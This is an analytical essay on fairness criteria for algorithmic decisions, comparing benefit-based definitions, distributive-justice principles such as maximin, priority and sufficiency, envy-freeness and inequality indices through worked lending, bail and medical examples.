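
| Type | Released in the minority | Released in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Backlash | 20 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Preventable | 10 of 90 | 80 of 160 |
| Dangerous | 30 of 150 | 20 of 100 |

In each group, 300 people do not reoffend: 200 safe people, 20 released people of the backlash type and 80 detained people of the preventable type. The judge released 180 of these 300, or 60%, in both groups, so equal opportunity appears to hold. But the people who would not have reoffended if released are the safe and backlash types, who number 260 in the minority and 240 in the majority. The judge released 180 of them in each group, which is 69% in the minority and 75% in the majority.

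In Blandin and Kash's table, the judge releases far fewer preventable people from the minority than from the majority, although they say that the judge conceals the difference partly by releasing more. The difference comes entirely from the backlash type. The judge detains 40 people of this type in the minority and 20 in the majority.

To fix this, they redefine who is qualified by considering the interests of both sides. A person is qualified if some decision would give them a benefit W of at least τ at a cost C to the decision maker of no more than ρ. In hiring, for example, a skilled candidate is qualified because they want the job and the employer gains from hiring them. The criterion requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of receiving a benefit of at least τ. In the judge's case, W is 1 for release, C is 1 if the person reoffends, τ is 1 and ρ is 0, so the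 safe and backlash types are qualified whatever the judge does.

Ordinary equal opportunity is again a special case, in which approval is the benefit, the cost is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, and ρ is 0. An approval then suits both sides only if Y = 1.

The loophole also closes without the second utility if Y is defined by what would have happened rather than by what the records contain. If Y means "would not reoffend if released", the ordinary formula gives 69% and 75%. Nobody observes this outcome for detained people, so Blandin and Kash suggest estimating it with causal inference methods. A finding of fairness would then depend on how good those estimates are.

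Including the decision maker's cost also has a moral consequence. The judge released 11% of the preventable type in the minority and 50% in the majority, but this difference does not count because releasing these people leads to crime, so they are not qualified. It would count under principal fairness, Imai and Jiang's criterion, which requires equal release rates within each of the four types. Blandin and Kash prefer their own criterion because principal fairness also requires equal release rates for dangerous people, which they consider irrelevant. If release is instead worth 1 to everyone and everyone has an equal claim, the minority's average benefit is 0.44 and the majority's is 0.56.

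The threshold ρ needs scrutiny for the same reason. If a lender can set it so that only very profitable loans qualify, fewer applicants count as qualified, and the lender owes equal treatment to fewer people.

### What a formal match proves

The equivalence proofs are correct, but results of this kind are easy to produce. Any criterion that requires the average of some quantity to be equal across groups will, by definition, require equal happiness if that quantity is called happiness. Pichler and colleagues treat equal accuracy this way. They assign a happiness of 1 to each correct decision and 0 to each error, so a defaulter who is correctly refused a loan counts as being as happy as a repayer who gets one.

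The proofs also hold when the decision harms people, because they require only that certain values differ. For example, demographic parity still follows if a decision of D = 1 is worth -5 to everyone, as it might be for a tax audit. Equal rates then mean that the groups are harmed equally.

An experiment by Blandin and Kash illustrates how much a fairness assessment depends on the benefit function. They tested six classifiers on 1,000 German credit records, which come with a cost of 1 for refusing a good applicant and 5 for lending to a bad one. They assumed that applicants and lenders have the same interests, so an applicant's benefit was the lender's cost with a minus sign, and any result other than a default counted as good. Fairness appeared to trade off against cost when measured by demographic parity or equal opportunity, but when measured by benefit, the classifiers with lower costs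 were also fairer. However, because nobody would default, a lender that refused everyone would get a perfect score on this measure, even though good applicants who needed the money would consider refusal a bad result.

Predictive parity is the hardest criterion to interpret as equal benefit. It compares only approved applicants, whose benefits can differ only by whether they repay. Repaying is usually better for a borrower than defaulting, but approval is a strange basis for a moral claim when the fairness of the approvals is in question. Suppose the bank approves only 4 repayers and 1 defaulter in group B and leaves its decisions in group A unchanged. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay, so predictive parity holds. Approved applicants' average benefit is also 0.60 in both groups, but the average over all applicants is 0.30 in group A and 0.03 in group B.

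Rescaling doesn't help, because keeping everyone in the average would require dividing by each group's approval rate. That rate changes whenever the classifier does, so the value of a loan would depend on how many other people got one. A fixed benefit function works only for a fixed target. If the target is that 80% of the approved repay, one can value approval at +0.2 for a repayer and -0.8 for a defaulter. Both groups in the last example then have an average benefit of 0, so they are equal only in the sense that neither gains anything from the bank's lending. Blandin and Kash's own version of predictive parity uses benefit to select whom to compare, namely the people who received a good result, and requires that the same share of them be qualified in each group.

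Insurance is a more natural setting for this kind of comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* treats the premium as the decision and the cost of a customer's claims as the outcome. It argues that, assuming differences in the groups' average risk require no compensation, premiums are fair if customers who pay the same premium have the same average claims in every group. On data from 678,013 French car insurance policies, a pricing model that ignored the age of the car systematically disadvantaged owners of cars less than ten years old. Adding the car's age to the model removed the disparity and slightly improved the predictions. Here, people who pay the same premium do seem entitled to the same expected cover. But the comparison measures value for money more than welfare, since a payout only makes up for a loss.

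Baumann and colleagues can reply that the match is meant to reveal the moral assumptions in the standard criteria, so that people can dispute them one at a time, and not to justify the criteria. The version of their paper in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* adds that this may help counter ethics-washing, where a company points to a satisfied criterion as proof that its model is fair. Blandin and Kash similarly see disagreement about benefit functions as an advantage, because it separates the question of how a decision affects people from that of what is fair.

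This is a good reply to anyone who defends a criterion by appealing to people's welfare, but it is weaker against other defences. Northpointe, for example, defended COMPAS by arguing that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Baumann and colleagues can rewrite that condition too, with the score as the claim differentiator and a benefit of 1 for Y = 1. But this shows only what Northpointe would have to assume if its claim were about benefits.

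Stating the benefit can still change a conclusion, as Blandin and Kash found when they compared two proposed maps of Chicago's 50 electoral wards. They began with a common criterion for dividing people into clusters, which favours an even mix of groups, so they defined a resident's benefit as the racial balance of their ward. But they could not think of a reason why a balanced ward was good for a resident, since one group could hold a narrow majority in most wards. When they instead defined the benefit as belonging to a ward's racial majority, the map drawn by an advisory commission looked more equal than the one the city council had chosen. However, a majority of residents is not always a majority of voters, because turnout differs between groups. In the 2020 presidential election, it was 53.7% among Hispanic people, 62.6% among Black people and 70.9% among white people. After they accounted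 for turnout, Hispanic residents were much less likely than Black or white residents to live in a ward where their group could expect to win.

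## Should groups benefit equally, or is another distribution fairer?

All the standard fairness criteria require something to be equal across groups. Political philosophers have long debated whether equality is the right aim, and some of their alternatives allow large gaps between groups. Baumann and colleagues turn four principles from that debate into conditions on a decision rule, such as the cutoffs for approving loans.

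### Four principles

Let b_A and b_B be the average benefits of groups A and B under a given rule, counting only people with equal claims. The four principles are then:

| Principle | Condition on the decision rule |
|---|---|
| Equality | b_A = b_B |
| Maximin | min(b_A, b_B) is as large as any available rule can make it |
| Priority to the worse-off | k × min(b_A, b_B) + max(b_A, b_B) is as large as possible, for some weight k > 1 |
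| Sufficiency | b_A ≥ t and b_B ≥ t, for some minimum level t |

Maximin comes from Rawls, whose "difference principle" in *A Theory of Justice* accepts inequalities if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own position in it, and thought they would guard against ending up in the worst one. Most theories of justice compare individuals, but *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* notes that Rawls illustrated the principle with the average expectations of social classes, which makes it easier to apply to groups.

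The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the case for priority in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture published in 1995. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. What counts is how badly off the person is, not how they compare with others. The formula in the table captures this only loosely, because a group gets the extra weight k for being the lower of the two, however well off it is. With two groups, the formula can be rewritten as:

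(k + 1) / 2 × (b_A + b_B) - (k - 1) / 2 × |b_A - b_B|

This formula is a multiple of the total benefit minus a penalty for the gap between groups, so it is a compromise between total benefit and equality. A formula closer to Parfit's idea would make each group's weight depend only on its own level of benefit.

Sufficiency goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, which argues that what matters is whether people have enough. For example, suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, everyone dies, but an unequal division could save eight people. Maximin also leads to the equal division if benefit means units of medicine, because any other division leaves somebody with fewer than four. Giving everyone enough would take 50 units, so a supporter of sufficiency has to count how many people reach the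 threshold.

The four principles can disagree about even a small set of options. Suppose a bank can choose among four rules with these invented average benefits, and that k is 2 and t is 0.10:

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Gap | 2 × lower + higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

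Equality leads to rule 1, maximin to rule 2 and priority to rule 3. Sufficiency excludes only rule 4, which has the largest total benefit, so the bank can pick the most profitable of the others.

The choice of rule depends heavily on k and t. Priority favours rule 4 when k is below about 1.3 and rule 2, which maximin also favours, when k is above 3.5. If t is raised to 0.15, only rule 2 meets the threshold, and no rule reaches 0.20. If any rule meets the threshold, the maximin rule does too, so maximin and the threshold principle conflict only when a bank wants to go no further than the threshold.

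The principles also differ in what an auditor needs to know. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* points out that one can check equality and sufficiency from the actual distribution, whereas maximin requires a comparison with the alternatives. Priority requires this comparison too. An auditor who sees only that group B averages 0.12 cannot tell whether the bank could have given the group 0.16.

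A higher average benefit for the worse-off group doesn't always mean a smaller gap between groups. Hertweck and colleagues found this among the best of about 40,000 combinations of cutoffs they tried for men and women on German credit data. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) argues more generally that research on fair algorithms has concentrated on equality and largely overlooked total benefit and risk.

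### The levelling-down objection

Rule 1 is the only rule in the table that benefits both groups equally, but both would be better off under rule 2 or rule 3. A bank that switched from rule 3 to rule 1 would be levelling down, which means reaching equality by taking benefits away without helping anyone. If equality is good in itself, the switch seems to be an improvement in at least one way, which many people find hard to believe. *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) cites Parfit's lecture, among other sources, for this objection.

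Some egalitarians, including the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, accept the conclusion. They defend equality as the best account of justice, even if it means levelling down, but allow that we may have to compromise between justice and other values. Rule 1 would then be the most just option but still a bad choice overall. This position is consistent, but a regulator who holds it needs to decide how much benefit to give up for equality.

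An egalitarian could avoid ever recommending levelling down by valuing equality at the rate implied by the priority formula. When k is 2, the formula ranks rules by their total benefit minus a third of the gap. Taking 0.1 from the better-off group lowers both the total and the gap by 0.1, so the loss in total benefit outweighs the gain in equality. The same is true for any larger k, because the penalty grows but never reaches the full size of the gap.

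A more practical reply is that a bank should collect better data, which might help it find more people in group B who would repay, instead of making anyone worse off. Baumann and colleagues answer that inequalities in society will still show up in better data, so making the groups equal may still require a loss to one of them.

They also suggest combining equality with a floor, so that the groups must benefit equally provided that neither falls below where it would be without any fairness requirement. (The paper says that no group may be "better off" than without the requirement, but the explanation that follows makes sense only if this means "worse off".)

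This condition can be impossible to meet. In the second version of the bank example, where group B has fewer repayers, group A starts with an average of 0.30 and group B with 0.05. Only 25 of the 100 applicants in group B would repay, so even a perfect classifier could not raise that group's average above 0.25. Equality would therefore require group A's average to fall to 0.25 or less.

A weaker condition would be to choose the rule with the smallest gap among those that leave both groups at or above their starting points. This prevents losses relative to the starting point, but the bank may still have to reject an improvement for both groups. Suppose it can give the two groups benefits of either 0.30 and 0.10 or 0.45 and 0.12. It would have to choose the first pair because the gap is smaller, even though both groups would prefer the second.

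The starting point may also be unfair. If the bank has a fixed amount to lend and has been favouring group A for bad reasons, the floor preserves group A's advantage, because the bank can lend more to group B only by lending less to group A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose a different approach, "levelling up", which *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* compares to sufficiency. Every group must reach a minimum rate, for example of approvals or of correct predictions, but the rates need not be equal. This removes the reason to lower any group's rate. However, a higher approval rate helps a group only if the additional approvals benefit the people who get them.

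### When equal treatment rates do harm

The cancer drug of Baumann and colleagues shows how additional approvals can do harm. With benefits of 0 for a cure without side effects, -0.4 for no treatment and -0.8 for side effects, treatment changes a patient's expected benefit by 0.8 × p - 0.4, where p is the chance of avoiding side effects, so it helps only if p is above 0.5. (The paper's text says that treatment takes patients without side effects from -0.4 to -0.8, but according to its own benefit values they go from -0.4 to 0.)

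The hospital treats everyone with p above 0.5. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, which the example attributes to clinical trials with unrepresentative participants, so fewer of them get the drug. The hospital already treats every minority patient whom the drug is expected to help, so it can raise the minority's treatment rate only by treating patients whom the drug is expected to harm. This is a reason not to require the same treatment rate in each group, even if everyone has an equal claim to live without cancer.

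Some invented numbers show how large the harm can be. Suppose that each group has 100 patients and that p is either 0.8 or 0.3. Treatment then changes a patient's expected benefit by +0.24 or -0.16. In the majority, 60 patients have the higher p, compared with 20 in the minority. If the hospital always treats the patients with the highest p first, the average benefits are:

| Patients treated | Majority | Minority |
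|---|---|---|
| Everyone with p above 0.5 | -0.256 | -0.352 |
| 60% of each group | -0.256 | -0.416 |
| 40% of each group | -0.304 | -0.384 |
| 20% of each group | -0.352 | -0.352 |
| Nobody | -0.400 | -0.400 |

Treating 60% of each group satisfies demographic parity, but it leaves minority patients worse off on average than if none of them received the drug. At 40%, both groups are worse off than under the hospital's original rule. At 20%, the groups have equal treatment rates and equal average benefits, but only because 40 majority patients have lost a treatment that would probably have helped them, without any gain for minority patients.

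Baumann and colleagues recommend maximin here, arguing that people are reasonably averse to risk where their health is concerned. The minority's average cannot exceed -0.352, and it reaches that level both under the original rule and when the hospital treats 20% of each group, so the two options tie under maximin. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing outcomes for the next-worst-off group, and it selects the original rule.

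The example depends on the hospital's cutoff matching the patients' break-even point. The hospital set a cutoff because treatment is expensive, and if costs had led it to choose 0.7, it would be refusing patients whom the drug was likely to help. Raising the minority's treatment rate would then do good until the hospital had treated everyone with p above 0.5. Even the best cutoff leaves the minority with a drug that suits it less well, and changing that would require better trials or a better drug.

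### What a group would choose for itself

An analyst can ask whether either group would prefer to be treated like the other, instead of comparing the two groups' benefits. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, take this idea from economics, where a division of goods is "envy-free" if nobody would rather have someone else's share. They measure a group's benefit by its approval rate, either overall or among people with Y = 1, and define two conditions.

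The first, preferred treatment, is for decision makers who use a separate classifier for each group. Let B_A(h_B) be the benefit that group A would get from group B's classifier. The condition is:

B_A(h_A) ≥ B_A(h_B) and B_B(h_B) ≥ B_B(h_A)

In other words, neither group would gain by having the other's classifier judge its members.

The second, preferred impact, requires each group to benefit at least as much as it would from a particular classifier that gives both groups equal benefits. Zafar and colleagues compare this to John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which two parties divide a surplus and each gets a fixed fallback if they fail to agree. The equal benefits are the fallback here. In the table of four rules, a bank could move from rule 1 to rule 2 or 3, because both groups gain, but not to rule 4, because group B would lose. Preferred impact rules out levelling down but does not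 specify how to share the gains.

Both conditions compare how the same group would fare under different classifiers, so they do not require comparing one group's benefit with the other's. Multiplying all of group B's benefit values by six would change the benefit gap but not the group's preferences. This avoids part of the problem of comparing benefits between people, but benefits within a group must still be measured on a common scale because the group's preference depends on its members' average benefit.

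Preferred treatment can be very easy to satisfy because it doesn't compare benefits between groups. A decision maker that uses one classifier for everyone always satisfies it, because the groups have no separate classifiers to swap. If the bank in the second version of the example uses a single classifier, it satisfies preferred treatment even though group A's average benefit is six times group B's.

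### How much accuracy the preferences cost

Zafar and colleagues tested their conditions on two artificial datasets, one with 20,000 examples and a simple linear classifier, the other with 4,000 examples and a more flexible classifier. The share of correct predictions was:

| Classifier | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group, no fairness condition | 0.87 | 0.96 |
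| One for both groups, equal approval rates | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Separate, with preferred treatment | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Separate, with preferred impact | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Preferred treatment reduced accuracy only slightly, but it also had little effect on approval rates. On the first dataset, the unconstrained classifiers approved 16% of one group and 85% of the other. The second group's classifier would have approved 20% of the first group. Training with preferred treatment changed the rates to 20% and 84%, which eliminated the envy but narrowed the gap only from 69 percentage points to 64.

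Preferred impact did not guarantee preferred treatment either. Under preferred impact, the second group's approval rate on the same dataset was 86%, but it would have been 96% with the first group's classifier.

They also used three real datasets: COMPAS records of 5,278 Black and white defendants, census records for predicting the income of 45,222 men and women, and records of 5,832 New York police stops for predicting whether the person stopped had a weapon. On each dataset, at least one group would have done better under the other group's unconstrained classifier. Preferred treatment removed this envy and was about as accurate as using no fairness condition. Preferred impact was more accurate than equal approval rates on all three datasets, especially on the police stops. Requiring both conditions was slightly less accurate than equal approval rates on the census data, perhaps because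 each classifier could learn only from its own group's records.

These comparisons may overstate how much accuracy is lost by equalizing approval rates. The classifier with equal approval rates also had to ignore group membership, while the others could use it. Part of the loss may come from that restriction, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. The restriction has a legal rationale, since anti-discrimination law often prohibits separate rules for different groups.

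Whether a group prefers a classifier also depends on how benefit is measured. On the first artificial dataset, the classifier with preferred impact made its additional mistakes by approving members of the group with the lower approval rate who belonged in the negative class. If the approvals were loans, these people would default. A group that counted defaults as losses might not prefer this classifier.

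### Preferring accuracy

In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) apply the idea to medicine, where patients want correct predictions. They think equality suits hiring and sentencing, but that in medicine the duties to do one's best and to do no harm should come first. A hospital may therefore use group membership if each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as a shared classifier that ignores membership ("rationality") and as any other group's classifier ("envy-freeness").

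In one example, two groups of about 600 people have opposite patterns, so the symptoms that suggest a disease in group A suggest good health in group B. Separate classifiers are wrong about 33% of each group. Group A is slightly larger, so a shared classifier learns its pattern and is wrong about two thirds of group B. If the shared classifier must be equally accurate for both groups, it is wrong about 50% of each, because any change that helps one group hurts the other. Separate classifiers are better for both groups than this constrained classifier, and in this example they are also almost equally accurate.

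A separate classifier can also harm a small group, because it has fewer examples to learn from. Ustun and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold with high probability if each group has enough data. Halving the smallest accuracy advantage that any group's classifier has in the training data quadruples the number of examples needed. Their method therefore splits the population step by step, for example by sex and then by age, and uses held-out data to discard splits that would make a group worse off. In experiments on real data, the method improved accuracy without breaking the guarantees on test data. They also found that the training method of Zafar and colleagues could violate such guarantees even on its training data.

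"Fairness without Harm" describes its guarantees as ensuring that a majority of each group prefers its own classifier, but this is too strong. Suppose a group's classifier corrects five of a pooled classifier's errors per 100 people and introduces two new ones. More people gain than lose, but the other 93 get the same result from both classifiers and have no reason to prefer either.

The method requires data on which group each person belongs to. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims for a similar guarantee when this data is missing.

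### A loophole in preferred treatment

*Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, 2020) points out that separate classifiers also leave room for deception. Suppose a bank uses one classifier to refuse everyone in group B and another to approve everyone in group A. The bank can design group A's classifier to recognise members of group B from other features, such as their address, and refuse them too. Group B would then gain nothing from switching to group A's classifier, so the bank satisfies preferred treatment even though it approves only group A.

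Hossain and colleagues close the loophole by swapping decisions instead of classifiers. They ask how much members of group B would benefit on average if each received the decision the bank gave to a random member of group A. The bank fails this test because group A's decisions are all approvals. Their version is also easier to audit because auditors need only the decisions and people's utilities, not the classifier, which companies often keep secret.

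If approval is worth the same to everyone, each group prefers whichever set of decisions contains more approvals. Preventing envy between the groups therefore requires equal approval rates, which is demographic parity.

When approval can do harm, the condition may require very little. In the second version of the bank example, a repaid loan is worth 1 and a default -1. Only a quarter of group B would repay, so a loan to a random member is worth -0.5 on average. With group A's approval rate of 50%, group B would average -0.25, which is worse than its actual 0.05. Group A would average 0 with group B's decisions, compared with its actual 0.30. Neither group envies the other, so the condition is met even though the benefit gap of 0.25 remains. The other group's decisions look unattractive because the random swap ignores what the bank knows about who is likely to repay.

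The condition is more useful where people want different things. In simulations of targeted advertising, Hossain and colleagues found it much less restrictive than requiring equal average benefits. Preferences of this kind are therefore a poor substitute for comparing benefits in lending, but they can reveal when a group would gladly exchange what it gets.

### Can one classifier make a distribution just?

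In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi object to treating group criteria as tests of distributive justice. Most theories of justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals, and no real decision system achieves it. They argue that group criteria can instead detect whether the shortfalls from the ideal affect some groups more than others.

A bank clerk who tosses a coin for every loan approves about half of each group, so neither group faces bias, but people with equal claims get different results for no reason. A distribution can also meet a fairness standard for individuals and still seem unfair between groups. Suppose six people earn hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60. Under maximin among individuals, it makes no difference who earns which wage, because the lowest is always €10. But if the three lowest-paid people all belong to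 one group and are as talented and motivated as the others, the distribution seems unfair.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi therefore recommend measuring both how close individuals come to the ideal and how the shortfalls are spread across groups. For maximin, the spread could be measured by checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the population. The formulas at the start of this section simply replace "individual" with "group" in each principle. Hertweck and colleagues reject this approach, partly because a group's average can hide members who are very badly off.

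Their alternative still allows levelling down, as they acknowledge. A decision maker can equalize the share of each group that has enough by pushing more members of the better-off group below the threshold. They suggest that one could instead require a minimum share of every group to have enough, but leave open whether any remaining difference between groups would be unjust.

Rawls offers a way to combine the two measurements. He gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so one would first discard the rules that are biased against a group and then choose the remaining rule that is best for the worst-off. This works only if the first step leaves some acceptable rules. In the cancer example, strictly requiring equal average benefits would discard the rule that is best for both groups.

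Another difficulty is that a single classifier controls only a small part of anyone's life. Hertweck and colleagues compare an algorithm to the social institutions that theories of justice usually assess, but they count only the benefit gained or lost through the algorithm's decisions. The group that benefits least from those decisions may be well off overall. Suppose rich applicants gain 0.05 on average from a bank's loans, because they hardly need them, and poor applicants gain 0.10. Under maximin, the bank should do more for the rich applicants because their average gain is smaller.

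The bank could avoid this by including people's existing wealth in the benefit function. But it would then be trying to correct inequalities it did not cause, and loans are a poor way to do that when the people who need money most are also likely to default. Taxes or public services might help them with less risk.

A more limited demand is that the system should leave no group worse off on average than it would be without the system. This is sufficiency with the threshold set at each group's average benefit without the system. Treating 60% of each group in the cancer example fails this test because it lowers the minority's average benefit from -0.400 to -0.416. It is fair to hold a decision maker to this standard even if it has no power over the rest of society. However, a system that passes may still give nearly all of its benefits to one group.

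## Do group averages hide unequal benefits between individuals?

Two groups can have the same average benefit even though some members of each gain a lot and others lose heavily. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures inequality among all individuals, using a formula that economists apply to incomes. It then splits the result into inequality between groups and inequality within them.

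### An index with two parts

The index requires a score for each person. Speicher and colleagues assume that people deserve the decision (D) that matches their outcome (Y), so someone who would repay deserves a loan and someone who would default deserves a refusal. The score is b = D - Y + 1, which is 0 for a wrongful rejection, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful approval. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* that a defaulter who gets a loan scores 2 because she receives more than she deserves, which other people would consider unfair.

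For n people with scores b_i and a mean score of μ, the generalised entropy index is:

E = 1 / (n × α × (α - 1)) × Σ [(b_i / μ)^α - 1]

The index is 0 if everyone has the same score. It falls when a person with a high score gives some of it to a person with a lower one, as long as the two don't swap places. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A larger α makes the index more sensitive to differences among high scores, and Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments.

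If group g has n_g members, a mean score of μ_g and an index of E_g, the two parts are:

- within groups: Σ (n_g / n) × (μ_g / μ)^α × E_g
- between groups: 1 / (α × (α - 1)) × Σ (n_g / n) × [(μ_g / μ)^α - 1]

The second part is what the index would be if everyone had their group's mean score. The two parts add up exactly to the total, which is not true of the better-known Gini index.

In the second version of the bank example, where 50 people in group A and 25 in group B would repay, the scores are:

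| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected (score 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Correctly decided (score 1) | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly approved (score 2) | 10 | 15 |
| Mean score | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Index within the group | 0.100 | 0.079 |

With α = 2, the total index is about 0.0896. The part between groups is about 0.0011, or 1.3% of the total.

Speicher and colleagues found similar proportions in the COMPAS data. As they varied the cutoff of a standard classifier, total inequality peaked at nearly 0.6, while inequality between groups peaked at only 0.01. The between-group share of inequality depends on how finely the population is divided. Dividing people by race and sex instead of race alone can raise this share but never lower it, and it reaches 100% if every person is a separate group.

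Discrimination can be serious even when the between-group share of the index is small. Suppose the bank makes 20 errors in each group of 100, but all the errors in group A are wrongful rejections and all those in group B are wrongful approvals. The mean scores are 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, yet only 20% of the index comes from the difference between the groups. The rest comes from differences within each group between people the bank judged wrongly and people it judged correctly.

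The index also depends on group size, which Speicher and colleagues consider an advantage. In their example, group A contains 70% of the people who should get a negative decision and group B contains the other 30%. If the false positive rate is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, inequality between the groups is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04. So when false positives are harmful, the same mistreatment raises measured inequality less if it falls on the smaller group.

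### Can a fairer result for groups be worse for individuals?

Speicher and colleagues prove that a classifier that minimises only the inequality between groups can have more total inequality than one that minimises total inequality at the same required accuracy. This is close to true by definition, since minimising one part of a sum cannot give a smaller sum than minimising the whole. The proof does not show whether the first classifier would have more total inequality than an ordinary one, which minimises neither.

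One experiment used COMPAS records of 5,786 defendants. It applied an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues to limit the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As the limit was tightened, inequality between the groups fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality also rose over part of the range, and at some settings it was higher than without any limit.

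In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) give an example of group averages hiding unequal benefits between individuals. An employer hires everyone whose productivity is at least 1. In group A, productivity is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each for a quarter of the members. In group B, it is 1 or 2, each for half. The average productivity of those hired is 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B, which violates predictive parity. To comply, the employer stops hiring people in group B whose productivity is 1.

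Each person's income equals their productivity, plus 1 if they have the job. The variance of income rises from about 1.2 to 1.6, and all of the increase is within group B, where incomes of 2 and 3 become 1 and 3. The gap between the groups' average incomes stays at 0.25, but group B is now poorer. Nobody has gained, so this is also levelling down.

Such harm may be small in practice. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, repeated the test with the same scores on two sets of US census records. Every method that constrained the groups' rates raised inequality within groups compared with an ordinary classifier, but on records about public health coverage the increase was below half a percent. The constraints also did little to equalize the groups' true positive rates on those records, so this was a weak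 test of whether equality between groups harms individuals.

Dentcheva and Tian's own method gives extra weight to errors that are worse than average, both within and across groups. On the same records, it reduced inequality within groups by about 10% and narrowed the differences between groups, so the two aims need not conflict.

Recommender systems provide further evidence that group averages hide differences between individuals. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models recommended films to 620 users. For the most accurate model, the Gini index of recommendation quality, where 0 is perfect equality, was 0.13 across 12 groups and 0.71 across individuals. Much of the inequality across individuals arose because, for many users, none of the ten suggestions matched a film they went on to like. On all three of the paper's datasets, the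 model with the lowest Gini index across groups also had the lowest across individuals.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

An inequality index ignores how much people have in total. Suppose one salary model gives five people 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first has no inequality, but the second gives one person 0.02 less and the other four more. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* uses this example to argue that a person should instead imagine being one of the five, without knowing which, and pick the model they would prefer.

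Rawls used this thought experiment to defend maximin, which would reject the second model because of the loss of 0.02. The paper instead follows a tradition that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility:

W = (1 / n) × Σ b_i^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1

Because of the exponent, an extra unit of benefit counts for less when a person already has more. A smaller γ means a stronger aversion to risk. With γ = 0.5, W is about 0.89 for the equal salaries and 1.00 for the unequal ones, so the chooser picks the second model. When models have the same mean benefit, W is higher for the more equal ones and ranks them in the same order as the Atkinson index, an established measure of inequality.

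Training minimises the model's prediction error while keeping W at or above some level τ. For linear regression, which predicts a number such as a salary, this problem is convex, so it has no false optima where a search could get stuck, and standard software finds the best solution. Yes-or-no decisions break the convexity, although the paper claims the same advantage in general. Its classification experiment replaces each decision with a continuous score, but it also fixes the length of the weight vector, which makes the problem non-convex again.

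The experiments used COMPAS records of 5,278 defendants and crime data from 1,994 US communities. On COMPAS, a wrongful low-risk label scored 1.5, a correct label 1 and a wrongful high-risk label 0. Raising τ reduced the Atkinson index and the differences in error rates between Black and white defendants, but also reduced accuracy. Being male counted against a defendant at low τ and in his favour at high τ.

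These gains in equality are less impressive than they look, because the differences in error rates disappear once everyone gets the favourable label. On the crime data, the model met high levels of τ mainly by adding the same amount to every prediction. The paper proves that this is optimal when a linear model fits the data perfectly and τ is above 1. The amount is τ^(1/γ) - 1, or 0.21 if τ is 1.1 and γ is 0.5. Adding it leaves the difference between two groups' average predictions unchanged.

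### When default counts as the best result

Both papers give their highest score to a person who receives a favourable decision without deserving it. This makes sense for a defendant, who benefits from release even if he goes on to reoffend, but it is backwards for a borrower who is ruined by default. In the bank example, error rates are equal, but more of group B's members would default, so group B has more wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful rejections than group A. Its mean score is therefore higher, at 1.10 against 1.00. With a default valued at -1, group B is much worse off, at 0.05 against 0.30.

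The error also affects which rule seems fairest. The table compares the bank's current rule with two extreme ones. The last column replaces the published scores with 2 for a repaid loan, 1 for a refusal and 0 for a default. These are the bank example's values of +1, 0 and -1, with 1 added to each to avoid negative numbers.

| Rule | Average benefit, A | Average benefit, B | Index, default scored 2 | Index, default scored 0 |
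|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
| Approve everyone | 0 | -0.50 | 0.044 | 0.833 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |

Under the published scores, the bank could halve inequality by lending to everyone, even though the average member of group B would lose more than half a unit. Speicher and colleagues prove a more extreme result: if a classifier cannot tell a group of people apart and fewer than half of them deserve approval, approving them all minimises the index. When only 10% would repay, approving everyone rather than no one reduces the index from 0.056 to 0.012, while accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. In lending, this is a flaw in the scores, though they present it as a conflict between fairness and accuracy.

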